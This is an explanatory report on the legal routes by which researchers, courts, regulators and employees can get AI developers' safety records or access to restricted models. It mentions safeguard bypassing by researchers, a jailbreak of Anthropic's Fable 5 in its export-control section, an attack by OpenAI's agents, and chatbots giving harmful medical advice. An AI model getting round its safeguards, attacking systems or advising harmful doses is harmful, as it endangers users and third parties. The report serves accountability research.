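Most researchers open an ordinary account and accept the terms of service without negotiating with the developer. These terms typically forbid users to bypass a model's safeguards, reverse-engineer it or use its answers to train a competitor. Someone testing whether a chatbot will help with a cyberattack may have to bypass its safeguards and so break the terms. The company would most likely respond by closing the account, which ends the research without any legal proceedings.

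The company could also sue for breach of contract. The social network X did so in 2023 against the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had collected posts automatically for its reports on hate speech. A federal judge dismissed the case in 2024, finding that X was trying to punish the group for its criticism. That ruling is somewhat reassuring for researchers, but a small laboratory might not be able to afford the legal defense, even in a case it would win.

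Computer-misuse laws are more frightening because they carry criminal penalties. The main American one, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, prohibits using a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) the Supreme Court held that a person exceeds authorised access by entering parts of a system that are off limits, not by misusing information they were allowed to reach. A federal court had already ruled in 2020 that merely breaking a website's terms was not a crime under the act, in a case brought by academics who wanted to test job sites for discrimination.

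A researcher who uses a paid account to get a forbidden answer from a chatbot is therefore probably safe from prosecution. The risk grows if the researcher opens a new account after a ban, or tricks the model into revealing other people's data. Companies can also describe ordinary probing in alarming terms. OpenAI argued in court in 2024 that the New York Times had paid someone to "hack" its products, after the newspaper used prompts to make ChatGPT reproduce Times articles. Britain's Computer Misuse Act, as passed in 1990, includes no general defence for good-faith research.

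Copyright law creates a further problem because it covers software. Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act bans people from breaking technical locks that control access to copyrighted works, even if they never copy anything. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions, and one already covers good-faith security research. In 2024 researchers asked for another to cover tests of AI models for bias and other harmful behaviour. The Librarian refused, largely because the Copyright Office concluded, reasonably, that the real obstacles were account closures and companies' terms, which an exemption wouldn't remove. Researchers can ask again in the round that ends in 2027.

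A safe harbour is a promise not to punish research that follows certain rules. A developer can promise in its policies not to sue researchers or close their accounts, and a legislature can write a safe harbour into law. Brundage and colleagues recommend that policymakers and developers adopt targeted safe harbours for people who follow established best practice, without leaving a gap in liability. Safe harbours usually require researchers to report dangerous flaws privately first, avoid other people's data and stop before they cause damage.

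A developer's published safe harbour is more useful in court than most corporate pledges. A researcher who relied on it would have a good defence if the company sued, since the company had given permission. But the safe harbour doesn't bind prosecutors, or another company whose system the researcher reaches. The US Justice Department has told its prosecutors since 2022 not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but that policy doesn't stop private lawsuits, and the department can change it.

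A safe harbour also gives researchers no new access. They still see only the public model, without weights, logs or internal test results, and they cannot make the company answer questions. If the company restricts a model to vetted customers, researchers outside that group cannot test it. A safe harbour may be the most valuable change for the many people who study public chatbots, but it would have done little to help anyone trying to find out what OpenAI's agents did in July.

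### The right to data under the Digital Services Act

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives researchers something much closer to an access right. It applies to online platforms and search engines that average at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated as "very large". These companies must share data with approved researchers who study "systemic risks", such as threats to elections, fundamental rights, public health or children's safety.

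To get data that isn't public, a researcher must belong to a research organisation, meaning a university or another body that mainly does research and is either non-profit or works in the public interest. Researchers must also be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds the work, show that they can keep the data secure, and promise to publish their results free of charge. A nonprofit evaluator might qualify, but a consulting firm that tests models for paying developers probably wouldn't. A journalist who doesn't belong to a research organisation can't use this route.

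A request runs as follows:

1. The researcher applies to the national regulator in the EU country where the platform has its base, which for many of the largest is Ireland. The researcher can also apply through the regulator at home, which gives a first opinion.
2. The regulator checks that the researcher qualifies and that the project needs the data. It has 80 working days to decide whether to send the platform a formal request.
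3. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes, on one of two grounds. Either it doesn't have the data, or sharing it would create a significant risk to security or confidential information, including trade secrets. It must suggest another way to meet the request.
4. The regulator decides within a further 15 days whether to change the request.

Unlike an evaluator's contract, this process lets a regulator decide whether a platform's trade secret claims justify narrowing the request, and lets the Commission penalise a platform that still refuses. The Commission can fine the platform up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover until the platform complies, which the AI Act doesn't let it do to developers of general-purpose models.

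This route opened on 29 October 2025, when the Commission's detailed rules took effect. Eighty working days is nearly four months, so a platform that contested one of the first requests could have delayed the data until spring 2026 without missing a deadline.

A second, older part of Article 40 covers publicly visible platform data, such as public posts, which researchers may want to collect in bulk. Nonprofit groups outside universities can use it, and they ask the platform directly. The Commission has enforced this part. In October 2025 it preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made the process too burdensome. That December, after a case lasting almost two years, it fined X €120 million for three breaches of the act, including obstructing researchers' access to public data.

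Researchers have also gone to court. In February 2025 a Berlin court ordered X to give Democracy Reporting International, a nonprofit, public data on debate before the German election. The court withdrew the order in May because it decided it lacked jurisdiction over X, which has its EU base in Ireland. Researchers who need data by a deadline, such as an election, can therefore get it too late even if the law entitles them to it.

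The act doesn't mention chatbots, and a model that answers purely from its training doesn't fit the definition of a platform or a search engine very well. The case for access is clearest when a chatbot is built into a service that the Commission has already designated, such as X. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation under the act into how X had deployed the chatbot Grok on its network. A researcher studying how Grok's answers spread false claims on X would have a good argument for access to data about those answers.

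Access to ChatGPT would be more valuable. OpenAI reported that its search feature had about 120 million average monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025, well over the threshold. But Article 40 applies only if the Commission designates the service, and the duties normally begin four months later. The Commission was still assessing ChatGPT in early 2026. It would also have to decide whether a designation covered the whole chatbot or only its web searches, and OpenAI would have a strong incentive to argue for the narrower scope.

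Even a broad designation would mostly help people who study effects on the public. They could request data on how often a chatbot gave dangerous medical advice or how it answered questions about an election, and perhaps the company's own tests of those risks. Article 40 covers services with tens of millions of users, so researchers could not use it to get access to a model that a developer keeps in-house or shares with a few approved partners.

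## Can lawsuits, public-records requests or employees bring safety records out?

A court can make a developer hand over safety records, but only to someone with a viable lawsuit, and often on condition that the public doesn't see them. Anyone can file a public-records request, but it covers only records a government holds, and a request for the American model-testing rules has so far produced nothing. An employee can point to records outsiders don't know exist, but the law protects employees only if they report certain things to certain people.

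### How discovery works in the United States

Discovery is the stage of an American lawsuit in which each side can demand evidence from the other before trial. State courts have similar rules to the federal ones, which work like this:

1. The claim has to survive a motion to dismiss. The judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and asks whether they make a plausible legal claim. Judges often put discovery on hold until they have decided.
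2. Each side asks for documents and data, sends written questions, and questions witnesses under oath.
3. The other side can object that a request is irrelevant or out of proportion. The judge weighs how much the evidence matters, what it would cost to produce, and whether only one side has it.
4. The judge can issue a protective order that limits who sees the material, sometimes to outside lawyers and experts only.
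5. If a party disobeys an order, the judge can make it pay the other side's costs, treat disputed facts as proved, hold it in contempt or even decide the case against it.

The early steps of a lawsuit are hardest for people who need secret records to show that they have a case. Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026), in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, call this a "Catch-22" because the company demands a better reason for each request, and the person suing can't give one without information that only the company has. Someone harmed by a chatbot's advice usually has the conversation, but a job applicant rejected by a hiring model may not know that a model was involved.

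Discovery is also limited to material relevant to the claim. A copyright suit won't normally produce tests of whether a model can help make a weapon, and a suit over one injury won't produce every incident log. If Hugging Face sued OpenAI, it would have a strong argument for seeing the company's records of the July attack, including records of how the incident was handled, which the investigators' agreement left out.

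### The chat logs in the New York Times case

The best-known fight over an AI developer's records is about copyright. The New York Times sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in late 2023, and the case now combines 16 lawsuits by publishers and authors, according to Mondaq's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026).

In November 2025 Ona Wang, the magistrate judge who handles disputes over evidence in the case, ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. In its *Memorandum of Law* (2025), OpenAI objected that more than 99.99 per cent of the conversations had nothing to do with the claim that ChatGPT reproduces the publishers' work. It offered to search them itself and hand over only the relevant ones.

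Wang rejected the offer because the other conversations could be relevant to OpenAI's defence of "fair use", the rule that allows some copying without permission. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists three safeguards that she thought protected users well enough: a sample of 20 million conversations instead of tens of billions, the removal of identifying details, and the protective order. District judge Sidney Stein upheld her orders on 5 January 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026).

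Wang's reasoning could matter in safety cases too. A developer that defends itself by saying it tested a model thoroughly makes its test records relevant, including unfavorable ones. The ruling also makes it harder for a developer to insist on deciding for itself which records are relevant, although another judge could decide differently.

In March 2026 Wang went further and ordered OpenAI to hand over parts of its president's journal and 88 million logs from before it installed a filter to stop ChatGPT from repeating copyrighted text (Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026)). A family suing over a chatbot could similarly request conversations from before a safety filter was installed.

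Winning a disclosure order doesn't guarantee getting all the records. In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly deleting logs and hiding for two years that it had tools to search its training data and ChatGPT's output. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI faces sanctions bid* (2026) quotes OpenAI calling the allegations "blatantly false" and an attempt to invade users' privacy. OpenAI opposed the motion on 14 August. Moreno's *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* (2026) reports that the penalty could include barring OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations in its own defence. There is no sign yet of a ruling on the motion. Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026) reports that in early November the publishers were also still waiting to hear whether the judge would decide the main copyright questions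 without a trial.

The public has seen only a small part of this evidence. Filings that became public in September 2026 quote the head of ChatGPT as writing that publishers faced an "existential threat" from OpenAI's products (Digiday's *Paywall violation ‘eviscerates’ fair use defense*). They also include Microsoft figures showing that people clicked through to the Times and the Daily News 83 to 93 per cent less often from its chatbot than from its search engine. But Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft director called AI scraping ‘the largest theft of labor’*, citing the news site 404 Media, reports that the documents behind the quotations remain sealed or redacted at the companies' request. Readers see only the extracts that one side's lawyers chose and can't check the context. The chat logs rightly remain under the protective order, because the users never agreed to publish them.

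### Suits over harm from chatbots

Families who blame chatbots for deaths and injuries need records that bear much more directly on safety. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had used the company's chatbot heavily. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims go ahead and allowed her to treat the app as a product in claims about its design. That opened the way to internal records about the design. The two sides agreed to settle in January 2026, so no trial made those records public.

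The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself, sued OpenAI in California in August 2025. They allege that OpenAI rushed its safety testing and that its systems had flagged hundreds of their son's messages for self-harm. To prove this, they would need test results, launch decisions and records of those flags, which only OpenAI has and which they could seek through discovery. OpenAI can also use discovery to request information from the family, and it reportedly asked for a list of people who had attended their son's memorial. Such requests may deter some families from suing.

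Settlements are a major reason the public learns so little from discovery. Cen and colleagues find that cases have often settled after court-ordered disclosure revealed clear flaws. Settling may be best for the person suing, but other users may never learn about the flaws.

Liability can also discourage a company from creating safety records at all. Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that developers have less reason to investigate and disclose new dangers if the findings may be used against them in court. This is a serious concern because society relies heavily on developers to discover these dangers. He concludes that lawsuits need to be combined with regulation, with officials or neutral experts checking that developers investigate properly. The EU's AI Act already weakens the incentive to avoid testing by requiring developers of the riskiest models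 to test them and keep documentation.

### Developers outside the case, and models that no longer exist

Many people deal with a model through another company. For example, a patient might sue a hospital over software built on a developer's model. The hospital would have to produce only the records it possesses or controls, which probably don't include the developer's tests.

The patient can subpoena the developer for documents or testimony, but courts protect companies outside the case more than they protect defendants. The subpoena must not put an undue burden on the developer, and the patient can't send it the written questions that a defendant has to answer. If the developer objects, the patient may have to open a second dispute in a court near the developer. Suing the developer as well avoids some of these problems, but requires a plausible claim against it.

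Defendants have sought the source code of TrueAllele, a program that interprets DNA evidence. Prosecutors use its results, but the company that makes it is not a party to the case. Cen and colleagues looked at 24 disputes over the code, and courts refused to order disclosure in 21. In 2015 a California court decided that published articles and patents told the defence enough about the method. In 2021 a New Jersey court ordered access, noting that the program's developer had written six of the seven peer-reviewed studies that supported it. The defence there could point to another DNA program, whose source code contained a choice that exaggerated the likelihood of guilt. The defence knew about that choice only because a court in an earlier case had ordered the code's release. One successful demand can therefore help people in later cases, provided the result doesn't stay sealed.

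The model may have changed by the time of a trial, because developers often update and retire models and a lawsuit can last for years. Keeping the weights isn't enough to recreate what a user saw, because the answer also depended on the company's instructions to the model, its filters and some randomness in the choice of words.

Parties must preserve relevant evidence once they can reasonably expect a lawsuit. Under the federal rules, the harshest penalties for losing electronic files apply only if a developer meant to deprive the other side of them. If the developer was careless, the judge can only repair the harm to the other side's case. A person planning to sue should therefore write to the developer at once and name the model version, settings and logs to keep.

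### The European rule on disclosure

Courts in much of continental Europe have traditionally given claimants limited access to an opponent's files. The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) gives injured people more access. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date.

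Under Article 9, a person claiming compensation must present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The court can then order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence it has. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must consider trade secrets and can restrict who sees them. The defendant can ask the claimant for evidence too. Courts can also require the company to present its evidence in an easily understood form, which would help a claimant faced with thousands of raw test files.

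Under Article 10, if the defendant doesn't disclose the evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective. The claimant still has to prove the damage and its link to the defect, but the court presumes that link if the damage is of a kind that typically comes from such a defect. The court can also presume a defect, the link or both if the claimant shows that they are likely and the case is so technical that proving them would be excessively difficult even after disclosure. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

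Developers would sometimes be easier to sue in Europe, because the directive also makes the manufacturer of a defective component liable. A patient injured by a product built on someone else's model might be able to sue the model's developer directly. But only individuals can claim, so a company whose systems an AI agent attacked could not use the directive. Individuals can claim only for certain kinds of harm, including death, injury, medically recognised psychological damage and damage to private property.

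### One injury in two courts

Suppose a developer's health assistant tells a man with diabetes to take twice the correct dose of insulin, and he ends up in hospital. He doesn't know that the developer saw the assistant make the same mistake in tests before launch.

In the United States, he could sue the developer for negligence and defective design, using his chat transcript and hospital records as evidence. If the judge let the claim go ahead, his lawyers would ask for all tests of the assistant's medical advice, complaints from other users and messages about the decision to launch. The developer would probably object that the request was too broad, and the judge might limit it to advice about doses. The developer would then have to hand over the test under a protective order. The man's lawyers would learn about the mistake, but if the developer then offered him a good settlement, other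 users might never hear of it.

In France, under the new rules, he could use the same transcript and hospital records to show that his claim was plausible and ask the court to order the developer to disclose its tests. If the developer refused, the court would presume that the assistant was defective. A sudden drop in blood sugar is a typical result of too much insulin, so he would also have a good argument that the court should presume the defect caused his injury. The developer would then have to show that the assistant was safe, which would be difficult without disclosing the records it had withheld.

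In France, the developer could still argue that the assistant only gave information. The directive's preamble excludes "information" from the definition of a product, and in 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not a defective product just because it printed bad health advice. The man would reply that his complaint was about faulty software, which the directive expressly covers. He seems to have the better argument, but the courts haven't yet settled it. If the assistant was on sale before 9 December 2026, he would also have to show that a later update was big enough to make it a new product.

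The French rule is better for someone who mainly wants compensation, because they could win without seeing the test. But it is less useful for getting the test itself, since a developer could accept the presumption, pay and keep the record secret. American judges can also treat facts as proved when a company disobeys, but they can threaten it with contempt too. Ramakrishnan suggests a change to American negligence law that would bring the two systems closer. If a model clearly failed to meet legitimate expectations of safety, the injured person could put the case to a jury without further proof that the developer had been careless.

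A US federal statute lets judges order people and companies in their districts to provide evidence for a foreign lawsuit, though a judge can refuse the request. A claimant in France could therefore ask a federal court in California for records at the developer's headquarters there.

### Records that governments hold

Under the US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), anyone can ask a federal agency for its records and sue if the agency refuses. The act doesn't cover a developer's own files, but it does cover CAISI, the federal testing body, which had completed more than 40 assessments by May 2026 (Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*).

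The Freedom of Information Act's fourth exemption covers trade secrets and confidential business information that an agency gets from someone outside government. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that business information is confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. A developer's own test results, given to an agency under a confidentiality agreement, would probably qualify. To withhold them, the agency must also reasonably foresee that releasing them would cause harm. If it decides to release them, the developer can sue to stop it.

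The government's own findings are easier to obtain through public-records requests, because the agency didn't get them from the company. A requester could ask for the final report of a federal test with the developer's technical details removed. The agency might reply that releasing even the findings would reveal confidential information or endanger national security, and judges tend to defer to officials on security.

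#### The suit over the testing rules

The main current case concerns the White House's secret review framework. Under the executive order behind it, participating developers give the government exclusive access to a model for up to 30 days, after which chosen "trusted partners" can use it early. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, requested the framework from four agencies on 7 August 2026 and sued them on 1 September in the federal court in Washington.

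Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) names the Office of the National Cyber Director, the Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. Protect Democracy asks for the framework's text, its legal basis, the terms on which companies take part and the participants' identities. It says it does not want classified material, such as the thresholds that decide which models the framework covers. It cites a White House official as acknowledging in August that the framework wasn't classified.

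In September the group agreed to narrow its request. On 30 October the cyber director's office replied that it was withholding everything it had found, which came to 30 records and 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the government's index of them:

- The framework itself is a seven-page document dated 31 July. The government withheld it as classified, as protected by a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and as part of internal deliberations.
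- A seven-page draft executive order from May is the only record the government offered on the framework's legal basis. The government withheld it under the exemption for internal deliberations and legal advice.
- The other 28 records are mostly emails telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access to a model. The government withheld them partly as confidential business information, because it had drawn the names from customer lists.

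The government's claim that the framework is classified looks vulnerable, given what the official said in August. The government may have classified the document later. A 2009 executive order allows that after someone has requested a record, but only with a senior official's personal involvement. The judge can read the document in private to check. The government's claim that the framework is exempt as internal deliberation also seems weak, because that exemption mainly protects drafts and advice, and this is a finished framework that companies already use. But the government also relies on the president's privilege over his communications.

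The government has a better case for withholding the customer lists. Attackers could use them to learn which companies have a powerful hacking tool, and competitors could learn whom a developer sells to. But withholding the lists also prevents a hospital outside the group from finding out who was given access. Publishing the criteria for choosing partners wouldn't create the same risk, and it would let outsiders judge whether the choice was fair.

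Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the withholding by 6 November. Delay alone can defeat such a request, because new models appear every few weeks. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA’s Frontier* reports that the government's backlog reached a record in the 2025 financial year and the Education Department took an average of 171 days to answer even simple requests.

Other governments' records are not much easier to get. California's SB 53 exempts developers' incident reports and risk summaries from the state's public-records law. Britain's freedom-of-information law covers AISI through its parent department but allows officials to withhold commercially sensitive information after weighing the public interest.

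### Employees

Unlike outsiders, employees know which records exist, but they also have much more to lose. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice after the agreements became public.

Several laws now protect people who report problems, but each protects a different group.

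| Law | Who it protects | What they can report | Who can receive the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague who can investigate |
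| California's general whistleblower law | Any employee | A suspected breach of the law | A public agency, a manager, or a colleague who can investigate |
| US securities law | Employees who report in writing | A possible securities offence, such as misleading investors about safety | The Securities and Exchange Commission |
| EU whistleblower directive | Staff, contractors, former staff, job applicants and shareholders | A breach of the AI Act or other listed EU laws | The company or a public authority, and the public in limited cases |

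Under SB 53, an employee who faces retaliation for making a report can sue. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report. The largest developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the person who made the report monthly updates on what they are doing about it.

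SB 53's main weakness is its narrow definition of a protected employee. It may not cover an engineer who builds training software and happens to see falsified test results, and it would not cover a contractor. The general whistleblower law would protect the engineer, but only for reporting a suspected breach of the law, and many dangerous decisions by AI developers are legal.

No American law in the table protects someone for giving information to an outside evaluator or a journalist. If OpenAI dismissed the three safety researchers over how they shared information with outsiders, SB 53 would probably not help them, because its list of recipients doesn't include outside evaluators. Adding evaluators whom the developer has admitted to that list would be a modest change, since they are already bound to keep secrets.

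The EU directive protects some public disclosures, for example when an authority has failed to act in time or the public is in imminent danger. The Commission's AI Office also has an anonymous reporting channel. The directive works through the national laws of EU countries, so an engineer fired in San Francisco probably couldn't rely on it.

Employees take more legal risk by copying documents than by describing them. A federal statute protects someone from trade-secret claims if they disclose the secrets in confidence to an official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected breach of the law. The statute doesn't cover posting secrets online, and an employee who copies thousands of unrelated files could be sued even if the report was justified. An employee is usually safer telling the attorney general what the records are called and where the company keeps them, so that the state can demand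 them.

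## Can anyone compel a developer to supply a capability it withholds?

No customer has a general right to use a capability that an AI developer withholds. The US government can stop a developer from supplying a model, as it did to Anthropic in June 2026, but cutting some people off doesn't give anyone else a right to be served. Two bodies of law might force a developer to supply a capability. The Defense Production Act lets the US government place orders that a company must accept, though a private firm can't invoke it. A firm that is refused access can bring a claim under competition law, but it would probably lose.

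An inspector needs a model only long enough to judge whether it is dangerous and report, but someone who demands to use it wants its work for as long as it is useful. The European Commission could evaluate Anthropic's restricted Mythos model under the AI Act, but the act would not let it use the model to find vulnerabilities in European hospitals' software. Britain's AISI also has access for testing. Access to use a model can come before the power to inspect it. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency received access to Mythos in June, two months before the Commission had any power to inspect it.

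The withheld capability is often a less restricted version of something the public can already buy. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Mythos 5.2 and the more widely available Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards that block or limit its work in risky areas. Serving one more vetted customer would therefore take Anthropic little work, and its main reason to refuse is the risk.

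### How the trusted-access programmes choose users

Anthropic chose the first users of Mythos itself. When it announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026, it gave the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also promised up to $100 million of free use. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one in an operating system known for its security. Anthropic feared what attackers could do with the same ability.

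In June it added about 150 organisations from more than fifteen countries, all of which first had to meet its security requirements. Many others wanted to join. Organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

On 6 October Anthropic moved to the Cyber Verification Program, which has published criteria, and put Glasswing's members in its top tier. OpenAI's equivalent is Daybreak.

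| Tier | Who can apply | What it allows | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Identity or business check, secure login |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised break-in tests, writing attack code | Background checks, company-controlled devices, proof of past work, up to 75 users |
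| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | The same controls and more, review with the US government, up to 25 users |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Organisations and adults | Defensive work, with fewer refusals from some general models | Identity check, and a physical security key for individuals |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | Authorised break-in tests and attack code, with specialised cyber models | Stronger verification, and separate approval for the GPT-6 Cyber model |

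Both companies limit what members may do. Anthropic keeps members' data by default to look for misuse, and bans some activities in every tier, including extortion and attacks that cause physical damage. Its members can use the model on their own systems, but a security firm needs further approval to use it for clients. OpenAI forbids members to use Daybreak for outside customers and points them to a separate partner programme.

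Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* accepts a security firm for Red Team Access if it has a recognised accreditation or recent public credit for discovering a flaw. A small firm with neither must have been in business for at least a year. A firm set up eight months ago by three experienced testers would therefore fail if it had neither, though it could still get Defense Access. The rule is crude but easy to understand, and the founders could get round it by finding a flaw and reporting it under the firm's name.

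OpenAI's standards are vaguer. OpenAI weighs identity checks, risk, intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which a large company can show much more easily than a new one. OpenAI also warns that a contract or purchase alone doesn't guarantee access.

#### What happens after a refusal

Neither company describes an appeal to anyone outside it. Anthropic lets a refused applicant reapply after seven days. This works well if a document was missing, but an applicant refused because of Anthropic's judgement will be judged by the same company again. Anthropic also reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

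OpenAI offers less recourse. An applicant who fails verification can try again only if the system offers another attempt, and OpenAI states that its support staff can't override a refusal or explain the checks behind it. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a post on the company's user forum, a security researcher described failing repeatedly although Anthropic had approved him at once and a teammate had got into OpenAI's programme. In August OpenAI removed some individuals' access because of its own technical error and asked them to verify again. One of them reported in *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* that the new check found him ineligible and that staff couldn't restore the old result. These are two users' complaints and may not be typical, but OpenAI's help page confirms the error and the lack of an override.

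General law gives rejected applicants a little help. Under EU data-protection law, an individual rejected by software alone might be able to claim a human review if the refusal affected them seriously enough. American civil-rights law forbids companies to refuse a contract because of the applicant's race. Neither rule would help the eight-month-old firm, because Anthropic turned it down for a lawful reason.

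### How Washington came to shape the lists

The US government first tried informally to influence who could use Mythos. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reports that officials objected to a planned expansion around the start of May 2026 over security and computing capacity. A larger expansion went ahead in June after what Anthropic called close collaboration with the government and others.

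Anthropic released Mythos 5 to selected partners and Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. On 12 June it received an export-control directive from the government, a type of legal order normally used to keep sensitive technology from foreign rivals. The directive barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States. Anthropic switched the models off for everyone to make sure it complied. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's note to clients, advises companies to consider whether they now need ways to check their users' nationality.

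Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of the danger. The company believed officials were reacting to a "jailbreak" (a way round Fable's safeguards) that amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. It said other public models could do the same, and that applying such a standard would halt nearly every new release. Stanford's Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, agreed that the action had no factual basis. The government may have had evidence it didn't share, but outsiders couldn't check whether it did. Anthropic accepted that officials should be able to block unsafe models through a fair process set out in statute.

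On 26 June the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a small group of approved American organisations. Fable 5, the more restricted version, stayed unavailable until the Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. It is hard to explain by the models' danger alone why the less restricted version was allowed first, although a short list of vetted users is easier to control than the public.

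Also on 26 June, at the White House's request, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers, all approved by the administration. Gold (2026), in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*, cites a memo in which Sam Altman told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer". OpenAI said publicly that this shouldn't become the long-term default. OpenAI had agreed to a request, but two weeks earlier the government had acted against a developer whose release it disliked.

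In July CNBC reported, citing two unnamed people, that the White House had begun deciding which organisations could use new models. One of the two said future rollouts would need explicit government approval of each partner. In the same report, a White House official denied this, saying that the government doesn't approve releases and that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies". ChinaTechNews reproduces the report in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

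The denial is accurate about the June executive order, which makes government review voluntary. But it doesn't fit OpenAI's account of the Sol release, and it is hard to reconcile with emails the government later described in the Protect Democracy lawsuit, which told AI companies which trusted partners could have early access. The fairest reading is that no law required companies to get approval for their customer lists, but officials approved names and companies complied.

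The government's review framework was also secret, and Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported in August that it was unclear who could be a trusted partner or whether foreign governments qualified. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) objects that officials left most open-source developers out of the briefings, though Fortune (2026) lists some smaller companies among the attendees.

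None of this gave anyone a right to a model. The June directive forbade Anthropic to serve certain people, and when officials lifted it, Anthropic could serve them again but had no duty to. Similarly, the government's approval of 20 customers for Sol allowed OpenAI to sell to them but didn't require it to. Even if our new security firm had persuaded officials to approve it, the developer could still have refused to supply it.

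### Can the government order a developer to supply?

The Defense Production Act of 1950 comes closest to giving the US government this power. It lets the president require a company to accept orders he considers necessary for national defence, known as "rated orders", and to fill them before its other work. In 2020 President Trump used the act to make General Motors produce ventilators. Wilfully disobeying an order is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison, and the government can ask a court to enforce the order. The act's definition of "national defence" includes protecting critical infrastructure, so in principle an order could cover a model that finds flaws in hospital or power-grid software.

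The Commerce Department's rules for these orders let a supplier refuse in some cases, unless the department directs otherwise:

- the buyer won't accept the supplier's regular terms of sale;
- the supplier doesn't provide the item or service;
- the supplier makes the item only for its own use and hasn't filled an order for it in the past two years.

A model that has never left the laboratory fits the last exception well, but Mythos doesn't, because Anthropic sells it to vetted customers. Anthropic could argue that vetting is one of its regular terms of sale, but the department could still direct it to accept the order.

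#### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The government came close to testing the Defense Production Act in February 2026. Anthropic had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million and wanted to bar the use of its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said publicly that the Pentagon had threatened to remove Claude from its systems, to declare the company a "supply chain risk", and to use the act to force it to drop the limits. He pointed out that the last two threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was dangerous and the other that it was essential.

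On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, rather than compelling the company to supply what it withheld. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the company was a supply-chain risk and that military contractors couldn't do business with it. According to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), the government usually reserves this label for foreign adversaries. The Pentagon relied on two statutes, and Anthropic sued over each on 9 March.

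The courts split, according to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. In California, a federal judge blocked the first designation in March and struck it down permanently on 27 August, together with Hegseth's order to contractors. She found that the Pentagon had violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process, as well as the law on how agencies make decisions. In Washington, the federal appeals court upheld the second designation on 25 September. The Pentagon can therefore keep Anthropic's products out of its own systems, but it can't use the first designation or Hegseth's order to drive away the company's other customers.

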